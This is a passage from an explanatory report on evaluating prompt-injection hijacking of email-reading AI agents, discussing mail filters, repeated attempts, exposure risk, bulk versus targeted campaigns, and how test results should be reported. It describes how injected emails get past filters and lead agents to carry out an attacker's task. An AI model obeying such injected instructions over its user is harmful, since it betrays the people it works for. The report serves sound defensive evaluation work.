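After a message gets past the filter, the agent still has to read it and follow its instructions. With the earlier figures for those two steps, each message has a 0.2% chance of success, and 300 independent attempts have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

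Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter usually gives the same result for the same email, so a 1% pass rate may mean that one email in a hundred nearly always passes and the rest never do. In that case, sending one of the blocked emails 300 times would not get it through.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows a similar effect in agents. CAISI tried five attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% after 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average could be 80% if, for example, four of the attacks eventually worked and the fifth never did.

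Blocked messages can also give the rest away. A provider that catches one can look for others with the same wording, domain, account or IP address, and some providers can remove copies they have already delivered. Suppose that each blocked message has some chance of exposing the whole campaign, after which the provider blocks everything else:

| Chance that a blocked message exposes the campaign | Chance that at least one of 300 passes |
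|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a 1% chance of exposure nearly halves the attacker's chances of success. An attacker can reduce the risk by changing the wording and using unrelated accounts, but getting each new account takes time or money, and the account may not have a good record.

One successful attempt can also help the attacker with later ones. A variant that passes once shows what the filter lets through, and it may pass again at another company with the same filter. Successful payloads tend to work on other agents. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. CAISI's attacks, developed for one of AgentDojo's four environments, also worked in the other three.

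### A mass campaign and a single message

A mass campaign and a targeted email can have the same chance of getting something delivered. If an email from the supplier's own mailbox has a 95% chance of arriving (an invented figure), 300 independent attempts with a 1% chance each are about as likely to get at least one email through.

Filters can recognise a mass campaign by its volume and poor sender reputation. A single message from a supplier's compromised account avoids both signals, but the attacker's main effort is taking over that account first. A test that starts with the payload in the mailbox doesn't count that effort.

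An attacker who emails 300 companies may not care which one falls for the attack. For that attacker, the 95% figure is the chance of reaching at least one of them, though each company's own risk of receiving the payload is still 1%. An attacker who wants one particular company's price negotiations gains nothing from reaching another.

A bulk sender also knows less about each victim. In AgentDojo, a payload that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using both correct names raised the success rate only to 47.7%, but getting either one wrong cut it to about 23%. A bulk sender would therefore do better to leave the names out than to guess them.

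### The case for leaving filters out

Developers usually don't control the filters in front of their agents. One customer may pay for a good gateway, another may exempt the supplier's domain from filtering, and a payload in a shared document may never pass through a gateway at all. A developer who counts on a filter that stops 90% of payloads could release an agent that is unsafe wherever that filter is missing. Testing without filters also makes two models easier to compare, because differences in mail delivery don't affect the result.

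Security researchers often assume a capable attacker for similar reasons. *LLMail-Inject* told participants how the defenses worked, to learn what a motivated and knowledgeable attacker could do. In the supplier example, the attacker sends an email with no links from a trusted account, so a test without filters may be fairly accurate.

### The case for counting filters

If a company's gateway stops 99% of a crude bulk campaign, an attack that succeeds 48% of the time when the assistant reads it will work for less than 0.5% of the emails sent, even if the assistant reads every email that arrives. A company that sees only the 48% figure may conclude that about half of all injected emails would work. It might then spend money on this threat that would do more good elsewhere, or give up a useful assistant.

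Researchers who build more complete tests share some of this concern. Chang and colleagues say earlier studies often avoided the hardest step, getting the payload retrieved. *LLMail-Inject* concludes from its attack success rate of under 1% that earlier benchmarks skip most of the steps in a real attack.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two kinds of attacker. Leaving filters out of a test changes the result little for an attacker writing from the supplier's mailbox, but could overstate a bulk sender's chances a hundredfold. A test report can cover both if it gives P(followed | read), the chance that the agent follows an injected instruction it has read, as a separate figure and doesn't present it as the chance that an attack will succeed.

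A test without filters may also fall short of the worst case, because its payloads may be weak. In CAISI's tests, the strongest standard attack worked 11% of the time, while the best attack testers developed for the specific model worked 81% of the time. A company that treated 11% as a cautious upper limit would have badly underestimated how often a skilled attacker could succeed.

### What a test report should state

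A report should let readers work out which of the three terms the researchers measured and which they assumed. For a test of the supplier's email, it could include these details, with invented results:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Route | Sent through a live mail service, or placed directly in the mailbox |
| Filters in the path | Product, settings, overrides and test date, or "none" |
| Sender | A new domain, or an account with years of correspondence |
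| Access to filtered mail | The agent could read the junk folder but not quarantine |
| Reason for reading | The user asked for a summary of the morning's mail |
| Attempts | 100 emails, including blocked ones, with no changes after failures |
| Results by stage | 80 delivered, 60 read, 12 followed |

In the example, the overall success rate is 12%, and P(followed | read) is 12 out of 60, or 20%. A reader with a stricter gateway could replace the delivery figure with their own to get a rough estimate of the overall success rate, though payloads that pass a stricter filter may be weaker.

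Researchers should count emails that the filter blocked as attempts, or P(delivered) will look like 100%. They should also report whether they could see why each attempt failed, since that feedback makes the next attempt easier. If the test includes a filter, they should report its false positive rate too.

Tests also need to define "followed", because an agent can start an attacker's task without finishing it. Wu and colleagues reviewed 127 failed attacks on email agents. In 25 of them, the agent completed only part of the task, chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong details. In another 12, the agent asked for confirmation or further permission. A more capable agent might have completed the 25 tasks, and a customer could turn off the safeguard that stopped the other 12.
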